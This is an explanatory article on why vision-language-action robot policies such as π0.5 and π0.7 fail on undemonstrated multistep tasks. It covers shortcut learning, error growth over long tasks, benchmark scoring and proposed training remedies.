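# Why robots that master trained routines fail on new multistep tasks, and the proposed remedies

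## Robot policies, long tasks and new requests

A robot policy is a learned function that turns a robot's sensor readings and a person's request into movements. Most general-purpose policies come from imitation learning, in which people steer the robot through a task many times by remote control and a neural network learns to reproduce the movements. Robots with such policies now fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso, routines that can run for minutes. But a robot asked to do a task that nobody demonstrated will often do the wrong thing, even when it can already make every movement the task needs. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want broader training data. Others propose having the robot write out its steps before it acts, leaving the choice of steps to a symbolic planner or a general-purpose language model, or training the robot to predict the effects of its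 actions.

### From a vision-language model to a robot policy

Engineers rarely train a general-purpose policy from scratch. They usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and produces text. From web data, it has already learned what a drawer looks like and what people keep in one. Engineers then train it further on recorded demonstrations until it outputs movements. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Google DeepMind introduced this approach in 2023 with RT-2.

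*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the startup Physical Intelligence, a model with about five billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). About four billion are in the VLM, Google's open model Gemma 3, and 860 million are in a smaller attached network, the action expert, which produces the movements. The model takes in up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and a text prompt.

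*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and points out that in both, the action module receives information about the scene only through the VLM. The robot therefore depends entirely on the VLM for grounding, the link between the words "air fryer" and the right object on the counter. If the VLM gets that link wrong, the action module can't correct it, because it has no separate access to the scene.

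A demonstration is a recording of what the cameras and joint sensors registered and which commands the operator sent, with a line of text that describes the task. Training does not treat the recording as a whole. In the simplest form of the method, which Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, call by its other common name, behavioural cloning, the recordings break up into separate pairs: one observation, and the action that followed it. The network then learns to predict the second from the first. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the version that VLAs use, with the instruction added and several actions predicted at once:

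$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ is the observation at moment $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the run of movements that the operator made next. The term $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability that the network, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to exactly those movements. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the average logarithm of that probability is as high as it can get. In words: make what the demonstrator did next look as likely as possible, given what the robot sensed and what the instruction was. The logarithm makes bad misses expensive. A policy that gave the demonstrated movement a probability of one half loses about 0.7 on that example, and one that gave it one in a hundred loses about 4.6. (Real movements are continuous,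 so strictly these are probability densities, and many VLAs optimise an approximation.)

The formula has no term for whether the task succeeded. Success affects training only indirectly, because people mostly record attempts that worked. The formula also doesn't constrain the policy on pairings of scene and instruction that are missing from $\mathcal{D}$. The training distribution is the range of scenes, instructions and actions that the data covers, and anything outside it is out of distribution.

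Once trained, the policy runs in a loop. It takes in the current images and the instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and then the policy generates another from new images. Nearly every large robot policy since 2023 has worked this way, according to Lazzati and colleagues. *Don't Throw Away the Tail* (2026) calls the number of movements in a chunk the prediction horizon $H$, and the number the robot makes before replacing the chunk the execution horizon $h$. During those $h$ movements the robot acts open-loop, meaning it doesn't use new camera images. A small $h$ lets the robot react sooner when something slips. It also requires running a large network more often and, as *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) notes, creates more joins between chunks that the policy generated independently.

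For π0.7, $H$ is 50 and $h$ is 15 or 25. Most of its robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk describes one second of motion and the robot follows it for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A five-minute task therefore takes 600 to 1,000 chunks, and small errors can build up from one to the next. The model receives at most six past frames per camera, one second apart. Anything from before then reaches the policy only through the traces it left in the scene or through text that a person or another model supplies.

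### A sweet potato and an air fryer

One of the tasks that Ai and colleagues set their robot is to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Their robot data held no episode of anyone doing this, although similar appliances did turn up in videos of people and in datasets from elsewhere. The task breaks down into four steps:

1. Open the air fryer.
2. Pick up the sweet potato.
3. Place it in the basket.
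4. Close the air fryer.

Each line is a subtask, one step of a longer task, stated in words. A skill is a behaviour that carries out a subtask and is short enough for the robot to run as a unit, such as pulling on a handle or closing the gripper around a lumpy object. One skill can serve many subtasks. For example, the pull that opens a drawer may also open an air fryer.

A VLA produces all its behaviour from the same parameters, unlike some older systems, which store skills as a set of small programs. Saying that a VLA "has" the skill of opening drawers means only that it tends to open drawers when the images and text resemble those in the demonstrations. This doesn't guarantee that it will make the same pull on an air fryer at the right point in an unfamiliar sequence.

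A task's horizon is the number of steps it involves, or the time it takes from start to finish. Ai and colleagues report that their new kitchen tasks take up to five minutes each. The order of the steps also matters, because a one-armed robot that picks up the potato first has no free gripper to open the fryer and must put the potato down again. Many VLAs can take the current subtask as part of their prompt, alongside the overall request. This is important here because π0.7 does not complete the task from the overall request alone.

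### What can be new about a request

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies new tasks by how they differ from a task the robot already knows. A change is visual if the starting images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. One change can be all three. For example, replacing a carrot with a zucchini changes what the robot sees, the word in the instruction and the shape it has to grip.

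The table applies the idea to the air fryer. In the first four rows, the robot has learned to load this fryer from demonstrations, but in the last two it has not.

| What is new | Example | Must the robot act differently? | A new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The fryer is red, and the demonstrations show a black one | No | No |
| Wording | "Put the orange vegetable in the fryer" | No | No |
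| Position | The fryer stands at the other end of the counter | Yes, it must reach elsewhere | No |
| Goal | The potato should go on the plate beside the fryer | Yes | Yes |
| Combination of known skills | The robot has opened drawers, picked up vegetables and filled bowls, but has never loaded a fryer | Yes, it needs a new sequence | Yes |
| A movement never learned | The basket comes out only if the robot squeezes a catch while pulling, and no demonstration shows anything like it | Yes | Yes |

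The last column needs justifying because researchers use "task" loosely. Gao and colleagues formally define a task as a range of starting situations, an instruction and a test of success. By that definition, even the red fryer makes a new task, which is useful for cataloguing tests but too broad for the present problem. A stricter criterion counts a task as new only if the robot could not succeed by copying one of its demonstrations, with allowances for appearance, wording and location. Copying would work in the first three rows. In the fourth, it would put the potato in the wrong place. In the fifth, the robot would have to combine pieces of several demonstrations, and in the sixth, one of the necessary pieces is missing.

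Gao and colleagues deliberately leave the fifth row out of their taxonomy. They concentrate on short tasks and on one change at a time, and they say they do not consider reordering subtasks. This is a reasonable way to keep the taxonomy manageable, but a policy could do well on every kind of change they list and still be unable to load the air fryer.

The robot would need to improvise, which means doing an undemonstrated task by combining known skills in a new order, using them on new objects, or finding a substitute for something missing (such as an ovenproof dish in place of the basket). Black and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they describe a robot cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen. Picking up a plate transfers readily if the training data includes enough plates in enough places. Other steps require using existing skills in a new way or order, and others depend on knowledge about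 kitchens, such as which drawer to open. Improvisation does not cover the squeeze-and-pull catch, because rearranging known skills cannot produce one that the robot lacks. The boundary is blurry, though, since a drawer pull that the robot adapts to a fryer handle is already a slightly new movement.

It is also hard to confirm that a task is "undemonstrated". Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is so large that they cannot say for certain which tasks are unseen. Nobody set out to record the loading of an air fryer, but the data may contain related behaviour under another label or as an incidental part of another job. Claims that a robot did something entirely new therefore deserve some caution, and they are easier to check when the training set is smaller and better documented.

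### Scoring a long task

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the simplest way to score a policy is to count the rollouts that succeed. In *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, each task has a list of goal conditions. A rollout scores 1 if every condition holds when it ends and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average score over all rollouts.

Success rate gives no credit for partial completion, so it discards a lot of information about long tasks. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) therefore recommends that evaluators also write a rubric for each task and fill it in as they watch. In its example, a robot must flip a pancake and serve it. One of the three policies looks worthless if judged on success alone, but the rubric shows that it grasps the spatulas and flips the pancake, and has trouble only with lifting the pancake onto the plate.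 This kind of score measures task progress, which is roughly the share of the steps that the robot completed.

For the air fryer, Ai and colleagues award one point for each of the four steps. A robot that does everything except close the fryer earns three points out of four, or 75% progress, but the rollout still counts as a failure. If it does this in all ten rollouts, its average progress is 75% and its success rate is zero. Another robot might complete seven rollouts, get halfway in an eighth and achieve nothing in the last two. Its average progress is also 75%, but its success rate is 70%. *Mind2Act World* (2026) explains that high progress with low success indicates a system that completes parts of a task but often fails to meet all the requirements.

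A policy can also complete a task and still get a low progress score. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a scheme for testing policies on real robots, gives each rollout ten progress points, spread over the stages of the task, and deducts half a point for every retry. A robot that completes the task after many retries therefore counts as a success but scores poorly. Progress scores depend heavily on such rules and on how finely the rubric divides the task. Ai and colleagues allot four points for loading the air fryer, two for unloading it and seven for toasting a bagel, so each point is worth 25%, 50% or 14% of the total. Progress scores are a sound way to compare policies on the same task, but they mean much less across tasks or papers, and someone using the robot to prepare food cares only about success.

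Neither measure distinguishes a robot that misunderstood the request from one that understood it but dropped the potato. Black and colleagues partly address this with a separate language-following rate, which measures how often the robot goes for the object named in the command, whether or not it then puts the object in the right place.

Tests on real robots are slow, so much of the research relies on simulation, and three benchmarks appear often. LIBERO has 130 manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations for each. In CALVIN, a robot arm at a desk carries out up to five written instructions in a row. BEHAVIOR-1K consists of a thousand household activities in simulated homes and other buildings.

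## What a robot does when a request departs from its training

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined what robots do when they fail as well as how often they fail. In most of the failures, the robot carried out a task it already knew. The result often looks arbitrary to the person who made the request. For example, a robot asked to put a plate on top of the cabinet neatly puts a bowl there, yet the same robot copes with most rewordings of its usual instructions. The study tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 after fine-tuning, which means further training of a general-purpose model on demonstrations of particular tasks (here, the simulated tasks of LIBERO).

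### Changes that call for a different action

A nuisance change, such as replacing a black fryer with a red one, doesn't affect which action is correct, whereas a counterfactual change, such as asking the robot to put the potato on a plate instead, does. A policy can pass every nuisance test by repeating what it learned, so high scores on these tests are weak evidence that it can work out a different action.

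LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO that another group released in 2025, includes both kinds of change. Chen and colleagues ran it on four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The table shows their success rates averaged over the suites.

| Change | Kind | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | Nuisance | 96% | 92% |
| Objects look different | Nuisance | 87% | 77% |
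| Objects trade places | Counterfactual | 27% | 1% |
| Instruction asks for something else | Counterfactual | 26% | 20% |

New appearances can lower performance too, and on the Long suite they cut π0.5's score from 92% to 67%. But in every suite, and for both models, each nuisance score is higher than each counterfactual score.

Scores on LIBERO-PRO need careful interpretation because its released code took the instruction from a file name, so the policy received the old instruction while the simulator checked for the new task. Chen and colleagues fixed this before testing. They also wrote a simple program that read the new instruction, looked up the true object positions and made the movements. It succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts at the changed requests in the Object suite, so the tasks were feasible, but π0.5 succeeded in only 11%.

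LIBERO-Plus, a similar benchmark from the same month, varies factors such as the robot's starting pose and the objects' attributes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues write in *LIBERO-X* that high scores on both benchmarks fall sharply after small changes, which suggests that the policies memorised their training data.

### The wrong task, done competently

To see what the robots did instead, Chen and colleagues ran 381 rollouts of π0.5, each with a deliberate change to the instruction or the scene. An annotator compared every video with the original task, the changed task and the other tasks in the demonstrations. π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of the rollouts, did what the changed request required or came close to it in 27%, and made no coherent movement in 4%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 73%, 14% and 13%.

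In most of the 69%, π0.5 stuck to the original task (200 of the 381 rollouts). In another 59 it carried out a different demonstrated task, and in five it joined pieces of several. The 69% understates the tendency, since two types of change were so mild that the old behaviour could still be right. Without those, the familiar share is 87% of 291 rollouts. These labels rest on human judgement, but a second annotator who checked 117 of the videos agreed 91% of the time on whether the behaviour was familiar.

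The familiar task a robot falls back on depends partly on how the instruction changes. When the researchers changed only the verb in the Goal suite, π0.5 kept to the original task in 27 of 33 rollouts. When they changed several parts of the instruction at once, it switched to another demonstrated task in 21 of 30. A policy that ignored language would have had no reason to switch, so the wording did affect what π0.5 did, even though it led to the wrong routine.

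In tests that moved or swapped objects without changing the instruction, vision guided π0.5's hand accurately but did not correct its choice of object. When researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts, so it was not replaying stored coordinates. When they swapped the target with another object, the robot still went to the target's usual place in 25 of 30. They then put the wrong object in that place and shifted it by 10 centimetres. The robot followed the wrong object to its new position and picked it up in all nine attempts.

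Chen and colleagues call this failure instruction-action binding, meaning that the instruction brings up a familiar family of movements and vision adjusts the details. They also looked for its cause inside the models. The action expert in π0.5 reads intermediate results that the VLM computes from the images and the instruction. The researchers took 45 rollouts in which π0.5 had switched to another demonstrated task and compared these results with those that each of the ten known instructions would produce in the same scene. In 34 of the 45, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot carried out. Comparing the wording alone identified that task in only 22.

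In a further experiment, while the robot worked on one task, they replaced the internal results passed to the action expert with results computed from a different task's opening images and instruction. The real scene and instruction stayed the same. With π0.5, the robot ended up nearer the other task's object than the original task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. With GR00T N1.7, it did so in 121 of 200. Both models went from completing the original task in all 200 rollouts to completing it in none.

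However, no robot completed the substituted task either. The replacement was a frozen snapshot, so the action expert lost the VLM's live view of the scene, which alone could explain many of the failures. The experiment is good evidence that the internal state steers the robot towards a target, but it doesn't show that the state holds a complete routine for the action expert to run.

### Why the training data permits this

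Chen and colleagues compare two idealised policies that reproduce the demonstrated movements in different ways. Write $s$ for what the robot observes, with $\ell$ and $a$ again for the instruction and the movements. A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to and finds it in the scene:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid g(s,r(\ell))\big)$$

Here $r(\ell)$ is the thing the instruction refers to, and $g$ locates it in the scene $s$. A lookup policy goes by the instruction alone:

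$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid k(\ell)\big),\qquad k(\ell)=\arg\min_j\, d_\ell\big(f_\ell(\ell),f_\ell(\ell_j)\big)$$

The function $f_\ell$ turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and $d_\ell$ measures how far apart two such lists are. So $k(\ell)$ picks out the training instruction $\ell_j$ most similar to the new one, and the policy makes the movements paired with it in training. The scene $s$ does not appear on the right-hand side.

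Suppose a robot learns "put the sweet potato in the bowl" from fifty demonstrations, with the potato always on the left and the bowl always on the right. Both policies reach left, the grounded policy because it finds the potato there and the lookup policy because it recognises the instruction. They assign the same probability to the demonstrated movements, so they have the same training loss and the data doesn't favour either one.

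The two policies behave differently only when something changes. If the potato is now on the right, the grounded policy reaches for it there, while the lookup policy reaches for an empty spot or whatever has taken the potato's place. If someone asks for the potato in the air fryer, the nearest known instruction may be the one about the bowl, in which case the lookup policy puts the potato there. This looks like a baffling mistake to the user, but it follows from the lookup rule.

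The same reasoning applies to the way these two models generate movements, which is called flow matching. Training mixes random noise $a_0$ with a demonstrated movement $a$ to give a blend $a_t$, where $t$ says how much of the blend is real movement. The network learns to predict the direction $a-a_0$ that leads from the noise to the movement. Because the loss is a squared error, the best possible prediction is the average direction, given everything the network receives. If each instruction came with one narrow family of movements, then

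$$\mathbb{E}[a-a_0\mid a_t,t,s,\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[a-a_0\mid a_t,t,k(\ell)].$$

Once a network can identify the routine from the instruction, knowing the scene barely improves its predictions, so it can reach a low loss without learning how the right movement depends on the scene.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem underspecification when several solutions fit the training data equally well, so success in training doesn't determine which one the network learned. They call it shortcut learning when the network learned a solution that relies on a convenient cue, which may stop working elsewhere. The mathematics shows only that imitation learning permits the lookup solution. The evidence that real policies come close to it is their behaviour in the 381 rollouts, which fits only loosely, since a pure lookup policy could not have followed an object that moved by 10 centimetres.

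If this account is right, more demonstrations of the same kind should not help, because fifty more with the potato on the left would still leave both policies with the same loss. Chen and colleagues tested this by training π0.5 on a quarter, a half and all of the LIBERO demonstrations. Success on every counterfactual test was at least 34 percentage points below success on the unchanged tasks, whether the model trained on a quarter of the demonstrations or all of them. Letting the model practise by trial and error on the original tasks didn't help much either, changing its counterfactual scores by at most four points.

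### When the scene gives the task away

The opposite shortcut is to ignore the instruction and go by the scene. People usually record robot data by setting up a scene and repeating one task in it, so a picture of a closed cabinet may be enough to predict that the task is to open it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that this leaves language with nothing to contribute. Their argument uses a standard bound from information theory, with $v$ for the images:

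$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The left-hand side is how much the instruction and the action can reveal about each other beyond what the images already reveal. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the images are known. If every scene comes with a single instruction, both sides are zero, and using the instruction doesn't improve the policy's performance in training.

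To test how far this holds, Lian and colleagues trained a model with the instructions hidden. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated-kitchen benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for the same model with instructions. On three of the LIBERO task suites, the model without instructions scored 90% (Spatial), 99.6% (Object) and 86% (Long), never more than eight points below the normal model. On a fourth suite, Goal, it scored 9.8%, against 97.4% with instructions. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a model without instructions has to guess which task is wanted, and it would guess correctly about one time in ten.

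This experiment is a strong criticism of the benchmarks, because a model can do well on three of the four LIBERO suites without any instructions, so high scores there are no evidence that it understands language. It is weaker evidence for Lian and colleagues' further claim that ordinary VLAs degenerate into policies that ignore language. The model that scored well without instructions had never received any, and a model that does receive them may still use them, as another of their results suggests. They trained models with and without instructions on two varied collections of real-robot data, then tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images. The model without instructions scored close to zero, while a standard model of the same design scored 55.2%.

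The two shortcuts are compatible, because the data determine which one a policy can use. In most of LIBERO, both the scene and the instruction identify the task, so a policy can use either. Some of the results from Chen and colleagues are therefore ambiguous, since a robot that keeps to its original task after the wording changes might be matching the nearest instruction or ignoring language altogether. The switches to other demonstrated tasks are more informative, and 44 of the 59 occurred in the Goal suite, where a policy can't tell the tasks apart from the scene alone.

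### Grasping well and choosing badly

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, separated choosing an object from grasping it. In their simulation, five objects lie on a table and the instruction names one to pick up. The movement needed is much the same for each object. The researchers recorded how often the robot grasped the right object, how often it grasped any object, and how often its hand finished within five centimetres of the right one.

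They first varied how freely the objects could move between trials. When each object stayed within its own patch of four by six centimetres, about the variation in LIBERO, a small VLA called SmolVLA grasped the right object in 90% of trials. That rate fell to 41% with patches of 12 by 16 centimetres, and to 2% when objects could be anywhere on the table. In that last setting, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no difference to SmolVLA and raised π0.5 from 4% to 6%.

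With fully random placement, SmolVLA largely lost the ability to grasp. It grasped an object, right or wrong, in only 12% of trials. Even with a single object on the table, and so no choice to make, it succeeded in just 15%. These results only weakly support Emukpere and colleagues' conclusion that the policies keep the skill of grasping but lose the link between word and object.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They went back to small patches and let each object appear in three of the five places during training, keeping the other two for the test. SmolVLA had seen every object and every place, but not every pairing. It grasped the right object in 44% of trials with familiar pairings and in none with new ones. Its hand finished near the right object in every familiar trial but in only 2% of the new ones, and in 31% of the new ones it grasped a wrong object. The robot could reach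 all five places, since it had done so in training. It seems to have learned where each named object usually lies instead of what the object looks like.

This is relevant to improvisation because the policy failed at about the simplest recombination possible, a known object in a known place. However, SmolVLA is a small model, with 0.45 billion parameters, and the researchers did not run this test on π0.5.

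### Giving the same words different meanings in movement

If a lookup policy fits the data because each instruction always came with one narrow family of movements, the obvious fix is to record demonstrations in which it doesn't. Chen and colleagues do this with pairs. Both demonstrations in a pair have the same instruction, but the scenes differ in a way that makes different movements correct. In LIBERO they created the second demonstration by mirroring the scene and the path of the robot's hand, replaying the result in the simulator and keeping it only if the task succeeded. They then trained on both members of the pair in the same update:

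$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[L_\theta(s,\ell,a)+L_\theta(s',\ell,a')\big]$$

$L_\theta$ is the ordinary imitation loss, and the primes mark the second scene and its movements. ECT stands for equivariant counterfactual training, the paper's name for the method. A policy that uses only the instruction cannot make both terms low, because the instruction alone does not determine which of the two movements to make.

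The robot must also be able to tell from the image which scene it is in. An early version mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in nearly the same parts of the image, and success on the unchanged tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the mirrored scene, avoided the problem.

The method raised average success with swapped objects to 59%, from 36% for a π0.5 model with the same training settings. The gain for changed requests was smaller, from 21% to 28%. Most of the improvement with swapped objects came from the new data, and training on the pairs together added two to five points in three of the four suites.

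The real-robot test is more impressive because it held the number of demonstrations fixed. A robot arm had to pick up one of four objects and put it in a box. One model learned from 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and the others from 400 spread over four layouts. When the researchers moved the objects and the box to positions that weren't in any training layout, the first model succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. Training on varied layouts alone raised success to 30 of 40, and adding paired training raised it to 35. Success in the original layout fell only slightly, from 40 of 40 to 37 of 40.

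CALVIN's original data already contains the same instruction in differently arranged scenes, so Chen and colleagues paired existing demonstrations without adding new ones. The share of trials in which π0.5 completed five instructions in a row rose from 58% to 76%. Each method was trained only once, so the exact gain is uncertain.

Paired training teaches the robot only the distinctions that vary in its training data. In the Spatial suite, every instruction names the same black bowl. After paired training, when the researchers named a new destination, the robot completed the original placement in 3 of 30 rollouts, down from 29. But when they named a different object, it still picked up the bowl, because training had never required it to use the object's name. This seriously limits improvisation, because engineers can vary the positions, objects and destinations they think of, but they cannot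 record a contrasting pair for every combination a user might request.

Lian and colleagues change the training objective but not the data. Their method, LangForce, trains the model both with and without access to the instruction. It rewards internal representations of the action that make the instruction easier to predict than it would be from the images alone. In SimplerEnv, this raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%.

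However, stronger attention to language may make a robot worse at adapting to new layouts. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, compared LangForce with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO. LangForce scored 48% against π0.5's 1% on changed requests in the Spatial suite, but 4% against 38% on swapped objects in the Goal suite. They suggest that LangForce adapts poorly to a new layout because it relies so much on the words. The 1% may be unreliable, because Chen and colleagues measured 53% for π0.5 on the same kind of test after correcting the faulty code. Figures from the two papers should not be mixed.

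Xu and colleagues' method trains the action expert on images and movements alone before adding language. In their comparison, it still failed most of the time, but its success rate averaged 27% across tests with swapped objects and tests with changed requests, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 14% for LangForce.

### Tasks that are new from start to finish

Most of these tests alter one part of a known task. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization*, by Zhou, Ye and colleagues, introduces AGNOSTOS, a simulated benchmark that trains models on 18 tasks and tests them on 23 different ones. Thirteen of the test tasks share a type of object or movement with the training tasks, such as cups or stacking, and the other ten share neither. If an existing model needed adapting to the simulated robot, the researchers fine-tuned it on 200 demonstrations of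 each training task. They then ran every test task 75 times.

No existing model did well. The best of them, π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, succeeded in 17.5% of attempts, and the open model OpenVLA in 13.6%. Every existing model failed completely on at least eight of the 23 tasks. Results were also uneven across tasks. π0 scored 97% on a task with a USB device, 85% on one with a fridge and 64% on one with a seat, and these three account for about three-fifths of its total. It scored below 10% on most of the others.

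Zhou and colleagues did better with a language model that received written descriptions of the most relevant training demonstrations and wrote the robot's movements as numbers. It averaged 30.1%, although the simulation gave it the objects' true positions, which a camera-based policy has to estimate from images. On a real robot, the same approach completed all three steps of clearing a table in 5% of attempts.

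Some of these tasks require movements that the robot never learned in training, so a low score does not always mean it failed to improvise.

Wang and colleagues kept closer to familiar tasks but made the training data more varied. People recorded 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 simulated scenes, so that each scene supported about six tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned five models and tested them at five levels, each of which added a change to the one before. π0.5 did best throughout:

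| Level | Added change | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 65.2% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2% |
| 3 | Rearranged layout, with extra objects | 36.0% |
| 4 | New appearances and unfamiliar objects | 24.1% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% |

Rearranging the layout caused the largest average drop across the five models, 12.7 points, which agrees with the swapped-object results. Scores on tasks with three or more steps fell to nearly zero for almost every model. The small drop at level 5 doesn't show that rewording is harmless, because the models were already failing most of the time by then. The benchmark also doesn't settle whether variety prevents shortcuts, because it has only 2,520 demonstrations for 600 tasks, or about four each.

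### From fine-tuned models to larger ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned on small datasets and tested in simulation. The simulation is probably less of a concern than the small datasets, because the real robot arm showed the same weakness after standard training. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at familiar positions but only 3 of 40 at new ones.

Fine-tuning matters more. π0.5 had learned from a broad range of robot data before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO, and a few thousand similar demonstrations may have overwritten some of what it had learned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test general-purpose use without such fine-tuning. Their percentages therefore apply most directly to a robot adapted to a handful of jobs, and are a poor guide to how often a model such as π0.7 would do the wrong task straight after broad training. The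 important difference between the two cases is in the data. The number of parameters is unlikely to explain it, since π0.5, with about 3.6 billion, is not much smaller than π0.7.

The explanation generalizes better than the percentages because it depends on how instructions, scenes and movements are combined in the data, not on how much data there is. Even a huge dataset can contain an appliance that people used in only one way. Lian and colleagues found some evidence of this in the two real-robot collections, where a model without instructions fitted the recorded movements nearly as well as one with them (a loss of 0.13 against 0.08). π0.5's substantial gain on CALVIN when the researchers merely paired demonstrations it already had suggests that variety in the data may not be enough either. But none of these experiments used data as varied as that behind the largest policies. A more direct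 test is to give such a policy an instruction that reverses what its data would lead it to do, as Ai and colleagues did with π0.7.

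## Why errors grow over a long task

A robot that starts the right routine can still fail partway through it. Each movement changes what the cameras see next, so a slightly misjudged reach puts the robot in a situation that the demonstrations it was trained on don't cover, and its next movement is likely to be worse. Over a long task, an error of a few millimetres can grow until the robot drops the object it is handling.

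### From one mistake to a lost task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on how much damage this can do. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 (no harm done) and 1. A policy has learned from an expert, and in the situations the expert encounters, it chooses a different action with probability $\epsilon$. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, then

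$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the policy encounters the same situations as the expert, so its chance of making any mistake is at most $T\epsilon$. After that, it may face situations that are missing from the training data, where a low $\epsilon$ does not limit how often it errs. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most $T$ of them. Multiplying $T\epsilon$ by $T$ gives the bound.

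With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, a policy whose mistakes had no after-effects would make one mistake per task on average. The bound allows up to 100 extra lost steps, which is the whole task. The bound is looser than necessary, but a policy with a 1% chance of error at each step and no ability to recover would still lose about 37 of the 100 steps on average. The loss grows faster than the length of the task. For the same policy, going from ten steps to twenty nearly quadruples the average loss, from 0.53 steps to 1.97.

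Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it control the robot. The expert then labels each situation the robot reached with the action they would have taken there. The engineers add these labels to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. The data now covers situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to, and the bound becomes

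$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy over all the situations encountered in training, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The important new term, $u$, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To see where $uT\epsilon_N$ comes from, suppose the learned policy controls the first part of the task and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes one action, which adds at most $u$, and only if the policy disagrees with the expert at that step. It takes $T$ such moves to give the policy the whole task.

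If $u$ is 2 and $\epsilon_N$ is 0.01, the main term for a hundred steps is 2 instead of 100. But the benefit depends on mistakes being easy to correct. A robot that misses a grasp loses a few seconds, but a broken egg may ruin the rest of the task. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the main term again grows with the square of $T$. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training, which can be expensive.

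Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation with a logarithmic loss can reduce error growth from quadratic to linear, even without corrections. Their proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert exactly.

### Continuous movements and action chunks

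Results like this one depend on the policy matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for chess moves but impossible for movements that can vary by any amount, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They proved that with such movements, a robot's error grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5%, for example, a tenth of a millimetre would become 13 millimetres after a hundred steps.

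Errors can grow even in a stable system, where the effects of a small push die away by themselves. The proof uses two systems with different mechanics, each with an expert whose corrections suit it. The demonstrations don't show which system the policy will control, and corrections that steady one push the other further off course. A policy that made no corrections would be safe on both, but it would imitate either expert poorly.

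This is a worst case. When Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot, its performance relative to the expert didn't depend on the length of the task. The proof applies only to policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of randomness. Policies that commit to several movements at once can avoid the worst case, as can ordinary policies if the demonstrations are varied enough. In an unstable system, though, no method that learns only from an expert's demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors.

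Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why committing to a chunk helps. While a robot carries out a chunk, it doesn't respond to its own small deviations, so it can't make them worse with bad corrections, and a stable system damps them. With long enough chunks, the error over the whole task is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The robot loses this protection if it predicts a chunk but replaces it after one movement. For unstable systems, they recommend randomly disturbing the expert's movements during some demonstrations, so that the data includes the expert's recoveries.

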